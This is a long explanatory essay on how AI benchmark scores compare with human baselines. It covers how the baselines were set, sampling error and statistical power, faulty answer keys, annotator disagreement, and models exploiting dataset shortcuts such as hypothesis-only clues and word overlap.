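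Differences in software may also explain part of the gap. The participants worked in Claude Code, while the AI system ran in the researchers' own program, with a three-hour limit. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 59.1% on the benchmark's main metric in Claude Code but 44.7% in the researchers' program under similar instructions, though it used more computation in Claude Code. However, Srivastava and colleagues averaged only the AI system's successful builds for the human comparison, which favours the AI system.

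Whether the people who set the human baseline should have AI assistance depends on the purpose of the test. For an employer whose staff already use AI, an assisted worker is the realistic alternative to an AI system working alone. But a model that lost to assisted people might still beat unaided ones, so an assisted baseline is too high for a claim about unaided human ability.

### The baselines behind later headlines

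The expert baseline of 89.8% on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, is an estimate, and nobody took the whole test to produce it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, used the 95th-percentile score on real exams where that data existed, a score only about one test-taker in twenty exceeds. On US medical licensing exams, for example, this was around 87%. For other subjects, the paper used "an educated guess".

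The expert estimate for MMLU describes a hypothetical person who is near the top in every subject at once. Crowdworkers scored 34.5%, only about ten points above guessing. A model could score 50 points higher than the crowdworkers and still be below the expert estimate.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has several expert baselines. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in the test's original results, experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set of 448 questions, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognized in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

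The figures for GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers usually report, are less consistent. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* applies the full set's 65% and 34% to it, while Stanford HAI gives 81.2% for expert validators. Diamond is supposed to contain only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If the 81.2% comes from the experts' original answers, it is inflated, because those answers also helped determine which questions were included. Applying the rule strictly would have given the experts 100%, so either the rule allowed exceptions or the score was calculated another way.

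OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* announced that o1 was the first model to beat them, but cautioned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in general. Against the 81.2% baseline, the first model to beat experts was the later o3, which scored 87.7% at the end of 2024. Some sources instead give an expert score of about 70%, which may come from OpenAI's experts, although *FrontierScience* credits it to the creators of GPQA.

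The highest score on Mercor's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is 94.2%, well above all these expert figures, so the choice of baseline no longer affects whether the top model beats the experts on this benchmark.

For OSWorld, the test of computer tasks, the human participants were computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the software or seen the tasks before. They completed about 72% of the tasks. People who used the same programs every day might have done better. In early 2026, AI agents were still slightly behind these students, but newer agents may have passed them.

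ImageNet's best-known human baseline comes from one person. The task is to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, and an answer counts as correct if the right category is among five guesses. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample.

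In 2015, Microsoft researchers announced that a model had surpassed human-level performance on ImageNet with an error rate of 4.94%. The human baseline it narrowly beat was the score of one well-practised person. Models had already beaten a second annotator, who made more errors, in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.7%.

The table compares these baselines. The MMLU model score comes from Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*.

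| Test | People | Conditions | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | High scorers on real exams | Estimate, partly guesswork | 89.8% | About 90% in late 2024 |
| MMLU | Crowdworkers | No special expertise | 34.5% | About 90% in late 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert validators | Their answers helped select the questions | 81.2% | 94.2% |
| GPQA, full set | Skilled people from other fields | Over 30 minutes on average, with web access | 34% | 94.2% on Diamond |
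| OSWorld | Computer science students | Unfamiliar software | About 72% | 66.3% in early 2026 |
| ImageNet | One annotator | 500 practice images, five guesses | 94.9% | Above the baseline since 2015 |

Stanford HAI's chart of human-relative scores sets the human baseline at 100% for all four tests. It also does this for MMMU, where the baseline of 88.6% is the best human expert's score. A model at 100% on MMMU has therefore matched the best person tested, while 100% on OSWorld means matching the average student in a group new to the software.

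### Which people should count?

The people whom a baseline is meant to represent are its reference population. The right choice depends on the claim:

- The average adult is a suitable standard for everyday abilities, such as reading a clock. Crowdworkers often stand in for this group, but they may not represent it well. Hartmann, for example, recruited only women aged 20 to 27, because they seemed most likely to do well on the task.
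- A trained worker does the task regularly and knows its rules. This is the natural comparison for an employer thinking about automation. GLUE's crowdworkers, with their 20 examples, were closer to new employees on their first morning.
- The typical expert matters to someone deciding whether to consult a model or a specialist. The relevant score is the average of qualified people who work separately.
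- The best expert is the standard for claims that a model has gone beyond what any person can do, as in Deep Blue's match against Kasparov.

Combining several experts' answers can set a standard that few individuals would meet. *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, had eight chemists answer the same 600 questions. They averaged 73.3% individually, but at least five of the eight chose the right answer on 94.0% of the questions. That figure would have been about 86% if the chemists had made independent mistakes and all the questions were equally hard. The group probably did better than that because its members knew different parts of the subject; one scored 94.1% within his own field.

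OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 140 errors. If it answered the same 600 questions, its accuracy was 76.7%, slightly above the average chemist's but about 17 points below the group's. Someone who can ask only one chemist might do as well with the model, but consulting all eight would be better.

As a standard for one typical professional, both this group result and MMLU's expert estimate are too high.

### A scale for the whole world's population

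Romero and colleagues propose measuring models against the world's whole population instead of a different group for each test. Their method gives every question a difficulty level that depends on how many people in the world could answer it:

1. They collected questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and a set of reasoning tests called ICAR.
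2. A language model rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale that starts at 0 and groups everything from 5 upwards.
3. Language models estimated what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. They received the question, the success rate of the people who had taken the test, and descriptions of that group and of the world's population. The models had to allow for differences in age, education, health and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school.
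4. For each ability, the researchers compared the ratings from step 2 with the estimates from step 3 to find how quickly success falls as the rated level rises.

A question's level is −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that can answer it and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A model's score on this scale could replace the claim that it beats "humans" with an estimate of how many people could solve equally hard problems.

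The main result is that no single base works for every ability. The original ratings assumed a base of 10, but Romero and colleagues estimated about 32 for the volume of material in a question, 17 for attention, about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. A one-level increase in attention therefore makes success much rarer, while the same increase in comprehension makes almost no difference. Level 4 on one scale can't be compared with level 4 on another unless the scales are adjusted. After that adjustment, current models compare better with people on knowledge than on other abilities.

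The estimates of worldwide success are the weakest part of the method. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues tested language models on a simpler task, predicting the success rates of everyone who took a test from the rates of one group, such as younger participants.

This worked well on ICAR, where the best model's predictions were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the smaller group's unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The predictions there also had a weaker correlation with the real results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the smaller groups' unadjusted rates did (about 0.83), so by this measure the language models made the estimates worse. That is a serious problem for a method that has to extrapolate across countries, and Romero and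 colleagues acknowledge that the models may treat Western norms as universal.

Better data could improve the estimates, but the world's population would still be the wrong comparison for many decisions. A hospital that wanted to know whether a model could diagnose patients as well as its doctors would need the doctors' scores, since most people have never studied medicine.

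## Is the gap larger than the errors in the test?

DeBERTa's half-point lead over people on SuperGLUE in January 2021 was smaller than the error in the human score. On most tasks people answered only a sample of the test items, and a different sample could easily have moved their average by more than half a point. The answer key also contains mistakes, and some kinds lower a careful reader's score more than that of a model trained on similar labels.

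### The luck of the sample

On BoolQ, the crowdworkers' majority vote was right on 89 of 100 items, which Wang and colleagues drew at random from the 3,245 in the test. Another 100 items might have been a little easier or harder. The standard error estimates how far a score typically lands from the score that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For a fraction *p* of right answers on *n* items, it is

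√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For BoolQ, the standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or 3.1 percentage points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. That is a margin of about 6 points either way, so the true human score could plausibly be between 83 and 95. DeBERTa's 90.4 is near the middle of that range.

Each BoolQ item that people answered was worth an eighth of a point on their overall average. If they had got 93 right instead of 89, they would have tied with DeBERTa on the whole suite.

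The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero for COPA, because people answered all 100 sampled items correctly. People who get 3% of such items wrong would still have about a 5% chance of answering 100 correctly (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the result is compatible with a human accuracy of about 97%. DeBERTa scored 98.4 on all 500 COPA items, so even the human lead on this task is uncertain.

COPA is an extreme case of a general problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars are typically far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The human samples for BoolQ, CB and COPA are all in that range.

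### The error in the overall average

If the errors on the eight tasks are independent, the standard error of their average is

√(SE₁² + … + SE₈²) / 8

The table applies the first formula to each human score. For tasks with two metrics, it treats their average as if it were an accuracy, which is an approximation.

| Task | Human score | Items people answered | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 100 | 3.1 |
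| CB | 97.35 | 100 | 1.6 |
| COPA | 100 | 100 | 0 (by the formula) |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | Questions on up to 166 paragraphs | At most about 3.7 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 500 | 1.1 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 350 | 2.1 |
| WSC | 100 | 146 | 0 (by the formula) |

MultiRC's error is the hardest to estimate because its questions come in groups, and eleven questions on one paragraph carry less information than eleven on separate paragraphs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that accounts for this grouping. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the formula raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it changed the standard error by only 10%.

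Applying Miller's formula to MultiRC would require each person's individual answers. Without them, counting each of the 166 paragraphs as a single item gives a cautious upper estimate of 3.7 points for MultiRC's standard error. The standard error of the overall human average is then 0.70 points. It would be 0.53 if MultiRC had no sampling error, so roughly 0.6 is a reasonable estimate, compared with a lead of 0.5.

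The human average of 89.8 has a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 88.6 to 91.0. If people and DeBERTa were equally good, chance in the human sample would still separate their scores by half a point or more about 40% of the time. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gave DeBERTa's score of 90.3 and the human average without a margin for either.

This estimate treats SuperGLUE's items as a sample of all the similar questions someone could write. If we only want to know how people would have done on the actual test set, the error is somewhat smaller, about half a point, because people answered every item in some tasks and a good share of the items in others. But a claim about reading or reasoning in general has to cover new items too. DeBERTa's score then also has a standard error, between 0.3 and 0.5 points by the same method, and the standard error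 of the lead is between 0.6 and 0.9 points.

Later systems had clearer leads. In 2022, Vega v2 scored about 1.5 points above the human average, more than twice that average's standard error. Chance variation in the human sample is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but problems with the tasks or the answer key still could.

### How large a gap could the test detect?

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. With a standard error of 0.6 points, a comparison on SuperGLUE has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of about 1.7 points between people and a model. On BoolQ alone, the gap would have to be about 9 points to give the same chance, and DeBERTa's lead there was 1.4 points.

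Comparisons between models have the same problem, even though models usually answer every item. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each GLUE task could detect with 80% power. They compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result:

| GLUE task | Test items | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
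|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the comparisons they collected had adequate statistical power. They suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

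Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance, because a small real advantage is more likely to pass the threshold when luck has inflated it. Something similar happens when many teams submit many systems and the headline goes to the first one to score above the human baseline. That system is probably good, but it is also more likely than the others to have been lucky. The single DeBERTa model that first passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE did so by about as much as one WSC item adds to the average score.

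### Using the same items for both

Part of the sampling error would disappear if people and models answered the same items, because an unusually hard sample would lower both scores. Suppose that people and a model answer the same 100 BoolQ items, with these invented results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 88 | 1 |
| People wrong | 2 | 9 |

People score 89 on the 100 items and the model scores 90. On 97 items, both are right or both are wrong. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, uses only the other three, because items with the same result don't help to separate people from the model. The standard error of the one-point gap is 1.7 points. It would have been 4.3 points if people and the model had answered separate samples of 100 items.

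This helps most when people and the model find the same items hard. If they had differed on nine items instead of three, the standard error would have been 3.0 points, barely below the 3.2 points in the real comparison. In that comparison, people answered 100 items and DeBERTa answered all 3,245.

SuperGLUE's organisers could have checked, without collecting any new answers, how DeBERTa scored on the 100 items that people answered. If it scored 94 on those items and 90.4 overall, the items were probably easier than the full test, and the human score of 89 overstates how well people would have done on all of it.

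### The choice of people

The calculations so far allow for a different sample of items but not for a different group of people. If *n* items and *k* people are both samples, the variance of the average individual score, which is the square of its standard error, is roughly

(variation between items) / *n* + (variation between people) / *k*

Adding items reduces the error from having a limited number of items, but not the error from testing only a few people. Suppose individuals' true scores on a task have a standard deviation of 6 points. The average of four people then has a standard error of 3 points, even if each person answers a million items.

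The human score for WiC comes from four people, and the score for MultiRC comes from another four. The WiC annotators all scored between 79 and 82. Each score is based on 100 items and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so they are this close partly by luck. No individual scores have been published for MultiRC. People would have tied DeBERTa overall with 8 more points of exact match on that task, and a different four readers might have scored that much higher.

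Card and colleagues found a similar weakness in studies where people rate computer-generated text. The most common design at one large conference in 2019 used three workers and 100 items. In simulations with typical variation between workers, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of the rating scale.

A language model often grades newer tests, and the choice of grader creates the same kind of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored choices such as which model graded the answers and how the researchers worded its instructions. More data made the problem worse, because it shrank the error bars without reducing the error from the choice of grader.

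Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a model's score can change from one run to the next. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one idealized example, getting two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third. Even an unlimited number of answers would cut it by only two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

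These calculations require no new mathematics. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, describes its methods as decades old but notes that researchers still mostly report evaluation scores without error bars.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Larger samples would not help with items whose official answer is wrong. Declerck and colleagues found a number of these in SuperGLUE. In one BoolQ item, the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, even though the passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo".

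In one MultiRC item, the question is what causes a moving object's motion to change. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A reader who gives both answers the same label gets one wrong, and so can't earn exact-match credit for the question.

Mistakes like these seem to be random slips, which hurt people and models about equally. Suppose that a test has two possible answers per item and that a random share *e* of the key is wrong. Someone whose true accuracy is *p* will then score

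(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a true accuracy of 95% becomes a score of 90.5%, and 90% becomes 86%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, but the more accurate side still scores higher.

Systematic mistakes in the answer key can change who scores higher. Suppose the people who wrote the key for a 1,000-item test misunderstood one kind of question and so mislabelled 50 items. A reader who answers every question correctly scores 95.0. A model trained on thousands of labels from the same people has learned the same misunderstanding. It gets 912 of the 950 sound items right and agrees with the key on 40 of the 50 faulty ones, so it scores 95.2, even though it made 78 real mistakes and the reader made none.

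Declerck and colleagues think something like this happens in CB. When a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", the answer key marks "they should abolish it" as contradicted. They object that not believing something is different from believing the opposite, and argue that the pattern is easy for a model to learn but confusing for people.

The CB label for "I don't think they should abolish it" makes sense, because someone who says that usually means that they shouldn't. It doesn't seem to have confused the people who set the baseline, who got almost every CB item right. QQP is a more convincing example, because BERT could learn labelling rules that Nangia and Bowman couldn't put into simple instructions.

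### A vote in Copenhagen

Declerck and colleagues also checked part of WiC's answer key against people's judgments. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, they gave 25 participants six pairs of contexts and asked whether the word shared by each pair had the same meaning in both.

| Word | First context | Second context | Key | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
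| line | I tried to make a call, but the line was dead. | A dedicated line. | Same | 11 | 14 |
| love | A mother's love is not easily shaken. | The theater was her first love. | Different | 9 | 16 |
| work | This dough does not work easily. | Work the phones. | Different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | Fall asleep. | She fell to pieces after she lost her work. | Same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | … a depressing picture of life in Poland. | … no clear picture of himself … | Different | 18 | 7 |
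| take | Do you take sugar …? | A reading was taken of the earth's tremors. | Different | 4 | 21 |

The majority disagreed with the key on three of the six items ("line", "fall" and "picture"). About 52% of all votes matched the key, hardly better than guessing.

The vote shows that people lose points on some items where most people would reject the official answer. It doesn't show that half of WiC is wrong. The same three items appear in Declerck and colleagues' list of problematic examples, so the six were probably not selected at random. On randomly drawn items, WiC's own annotators agreed with the key 80% of the time.

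Such items may have held back models as well as people on WiC.

Estimating how much of an answer key is wrong requires a random sample. *CHIRP* (2025) found that the key was wrong for 9 of 100 random items from GQA, a test of questions about photographs. The 95% interval runs from 3.4% to 14.6%, so checking 100 items gives only a rough estimate. Declerck and colleagues' examples from SuperGLUE show that errors exist but can't show how common they are.

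### Items on which everyone agreed

Another approach is to leave out the items that people disagree about. Counting only the GLUE items where all five crowdworkers gave the same answer raised the human average by 6.6 points and BERT's by 3.0. Nangia and Bowman reasoned that this removes items that the instructions didn't cover properly and items that are hard even for someone who understands the task. BERT had learned the tasks from large training sets, so unclear instructions should not have affected it. A much larger gain for people would therefore suggest that unclear instructions had lowered the human score.

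The results for four of the tasks fit this explanation. Where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average.

| Task | People, all items | BERT, all items | People, unanimous items | BERT, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 85.3 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |

BERT scored higher than people on MRPC and QNLI overall but lower on the unanimous items. On QQP, its lead shrank from nearly 11 points to 3.5 on those items.

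However, selecting items by human agreement would favour people even if the instructions and the key were perfect. Suppose five voters do a two-answer task, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is right on 94.2% of all items. All five are right on 32.8% of items and all five are wrong on only 0.03%, so they are right on 99.9% of the items where they all agree. Keeping only those items raises the majority's score by nearly 6 points, about as much as the real human average gained on GLUE.

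BERT's gain of 3.0 points is better evidence because BERT's predictions were not used to choose the items. But the score could have risen either because the unanimous items have more reliable labels or because they are easier. A fairer test would use one group of people to select the items and another to set the human score.

In the same data, models scored lower on the unanimous items of some tasks than on the full set. Declerck and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned quirks of the answer key. The clearest drop is on WNLI, where BERT fell from 65.1 to 59.3. But no system had yet beaten a program that always gave WNLI's most common answer, so BERT had probably not learned enough about the task to pick up its quirks. The drop may only mean that this answer was less common among the unanimous items.

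### How often do people agree with the key?

On some tests, people disagree with the official answers so often that a "human-level" score has little meaning. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, gave people 30 random items from each of ten tests. Most came from BIG-bench, the suite on which PaLM had beaten the average person. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer, and fewer than half agreed with it on more than a quarter of the items.

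A revised version of the paper reports on nine of the tests. Average agreement ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on the Social support test, where the task is to judge whether a comment is supportive, neutral or unsupportive. One item is "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Most participants found it supportive, but the answer key lists it as unsupportive.

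The 45% figure needs some caution. Participants answered with a slider from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted 34 to 66 as neutral, so someone who found a comment mildly supportive and chose 60 would be counted as disagreeing with a "supportive" label. The paper also calls 45% below chance, taking chance to be 50%, but random guessing among three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. Ying and colleagues chose tests that need no special knowledge, many of them about social situations, where opinions differ more than they do about arithmetic.

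Even so, a model that scored 90% on Social support would match the answer key twice as often as these participants did. It would be very good at predicting the labels, but its score would be poor evidence that it recognizes support better than people do.

### Is 42% of a popular mathematics test wrong?

A much-quoted figure on faulty tests seems to be based on a misunderstanding. In the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI warns of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations" and gives 42% as the share of invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The figure comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, in which Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) were measuring something else.

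Truong and colleagues designed a method for finding faulty items without reading the whole test. Models that do well on the other items should usually do better on a sound item too, so an item that weak models tend to get right and strong models tend to get wrong may be faulty. The method ranks items by how far they depart from the expected pattern, and experts check the 50 most suspicious. Precision@50, the label on Stanford HAI's chart, is the share of those 50 that turn out to be invalid.

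A high value means the method is good at finding faulty items. It doesn't give the error rate of the test, because the experts looked only at items that already seemed suspicious.

The percentages on the chart also appear to be wrong. One item in 50 is 2%, so every value of Precision@50 should be an even number, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The figures are probably counts of items. If so, 42 of the 50 suspicious GSM8K items were invalid, or 84%, which matches the highest precision that Truong and colleagues report.

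The 42 items are about 4% of the 997 GSM8K items in the study. That is a minimum, since experts didn't check the rest. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 5% for the whole test, and in one experiment they use labels that mark 88 of the 997 items, or 9%, as invalid.

The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K items, then checked its judgments and found about 30 of the items invalid. Only about two of these had an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key. In the other 28 or so, the scoring software rejected correct answers because of their format. On one question, it accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

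Faults in a test can change scores by more than the difference between two good models. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before researchers corrected the test and second from the top afterwards. The scoring software would also have marked a person wrong for writing "$7.00", so human and model scores are comparable only if the same software scores both and the answer format gives people no advantage.

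### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Correcting every mistake would still leave items on which reasonable people disagree. One RTE item has the premise "In most Pacific countries there are very few women in parliament." According to the answer key, this implies that women are poorly represented in parliament. Declerck and colleagues disagree, because the premise is only about the Pacific and the conclusion could be about the whole world. Either answer is reasonable, depending on whether the reader takes the conclusion to be about the same countries as the premise.

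More careful annotators would not necessarily settle such cases. Declerck and colleagues cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) as evidence that people inherently disagree about what one sentence implies about another. Ying and colleagues found items on which participants split into two groups at opposite ends of the scale, often with high confidence. One was whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." is ironic. They distinguish this from disagreement that arises when people understand the task differently, which better instructions might reduce.

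An answer key has only one correct answer per item, even when people disagree, and this limits how well people can score. Suppose a test has 100 items with two possible answers each. Everyone agrees with the key on 80 of them. On the other 20, people split 60 to 40, and the key uses the more popular answer. The average person then scores 92 without making anything that most people would call a mistake. A majority vote of five people scores about 94, because the majority in such a small group sometimes differs from the majority overall. A model that always predicts the more popular answer scores 100.

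If a single annotator wrote the key instead, the key would have the less popular answer on about 8 of the 20 divided items. The average person would score about 90, and the model that predicts the popular answer would score about 92. To do much better, a model would have to predict that annotator's personal opinions, which it might learn from the annotator's other labels in the training data.

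## Does a higher score show that the model has the ability the test is named after?

A high score is good evidence that a model will do well on similar questions. It is weaker evidence that the model has the ability the test is named after, because a model can sometimes reach the right answers by a method that would fail elsewhere.

### Why the same score means more for a person

Someone who passes a reading test can usually summarise an article or follow written instructions, even if the test included neither. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

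Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people could have. A small set *S* of examples, used as test questions, is a keystone if the only *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\*. A person who answers those questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. The same doesn't follow for a model, because its interpretation may lie outside *F*ₕ. It could agree with *f*\* on all of *S* and still mislabel other examples.

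To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. On those concepts, they failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They also got a little over a quarter of the questions about recognising examples wrong, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale counts guessing as 100%.

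The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. Also, people probably can't use every concept they can define. Many students, for example, could recite the rules of a Shakespearean sonnet but couldn't write one.

### Judging what follows from a text without seeing it

The best-known evidence that models can score well for the wrong reasons comes from tests like MNLI, one of the nine GLUE tasks. Each item pairs a premise with a second sentence, the hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple program on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It never saw a premise, so it should have done little better than guessing.

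| Test | Always giving the most common answer | Program that saw only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (premises from photo captions) | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MNLI, unfamiliar kinds of text | 35.2 | 52.3 |

The program could do this because many crowdworkers had used the same tricks to write the hypotheses. For each premise, they had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false sentence says that she is not taking money for them, and the uncertain one adds that she is providing for her family. As a result, words such as "no" and "never" suggested a contradiction, and an added motive suggested that the premise left the matter open.

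These figures overstate how many items can be answered from the clues, since guessing alone gets a third of all items right. If the program answered some items correctly from the clues and guessed on the rest, the clues would have been enough for about half of SNLI and 30% of MNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then checked whether better models, which did see the premises, benefited from the same clues. On the familiar half of MNLI, the best of three models scored 87.6 on items that the hypothesis-only program got right and 64.1 on the others. The clues probably helped, but 64.1 is far above what guessing would score, so the model must have learned something else too.

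Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same approach on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always giving the most common answer. On one it scored 86.6, above the best published result at the time, 80.6. But some hypotheses, such as "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", can be judged from general knowledge, and a model that does so hasn't exploited a flaw in the wording.

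### When word overlap misleads

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned another shortcut, that of assuming a premise implies any sentence made from its words. In MNLI's training data, this rule gives the right answer for 2,158 items and the wrong one for 261. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs. The rule gives the right answer for half of them, so a model that follows it will score close to 100% on that half and close to 0% on the other.

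BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, did almost exactly that. Guessing would score 50 in every cell of this table.

| What the hypothesis consists of | Example of a false inference | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95 | 16 |
| Consecutive words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99 | 4 |
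| A complete clause from the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98 | 16 |

BERT scored 0 on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similarly low score, 9.5%, for a newly trained BERT on the items where overlapping words mislead.

This was hard to predict from BERT's MNLI score of 84%, which was about 8 points below that of Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers. On the HANS items where the rule fails, BERT averaged 12%, compared with 77% for a group of 95 crowdworkers. These crowdworkers also scored 75% where the rule works, so they made many mistakes but don't seem to have been following the rule. Three linguists averaged 97% on the whole test.

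The failure came largely from the training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI's training set, making it about 8% larger. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score stayed at 84%. But the results were mixed when they left some sentence types out of the extra data. BERT got none of the valid inferences from passive sentences right. It may have learned a new shortcut, because the passive sentences that remained in the extra data were all examples of false inferences.

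These findings bear more directly on GLUE than on DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result. RTE, a SuperGLUE task of the same kind, doesn't seem to have such obvious clues in its hypotheses. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a hypothesis-only program on RTE, and it scored 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Still, DeBERTa was within half a point of people on RTE but 9.9 points behind them on SuperGLUE's expert-written set, which tests the same skill with different sentences.

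### Do newer models still use the shortcuts?

HANS was still useful in 2024, when Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral models on it in *Lost in Inference* and found clear differences between the smaller and larger ones.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight newer language models, from GPT-4o to Grok 4.7, by deleting words. If a model still gets the answer after every noun has gone, it probably didn't need to understand the sentences. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

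*R* = 100 × (score with words missing − chance) / (normal score − chance)

A model that normally scores 90 on MNLI and drops to 60 without nouns has an *R* of 47, since chance is about 33.

With the nouns removed from the test items, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar amounts on both (43% and 38%), though it answered only 400 items per task.

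This comparison can't show whether the models relied on shortcuts or on memory, because they might have seen MNLI in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore created 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its known clues. The imitations were likely to contain those clues, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had already found similar ones in items written by language models.

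| | MNLI-style items | Items without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Advantage kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Advantage kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models handled missing nouns better on the MNLI-style items. The pattern reversed for the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs, a condition that removes words like "not" and "never". The models therefore use the clues when they are available.

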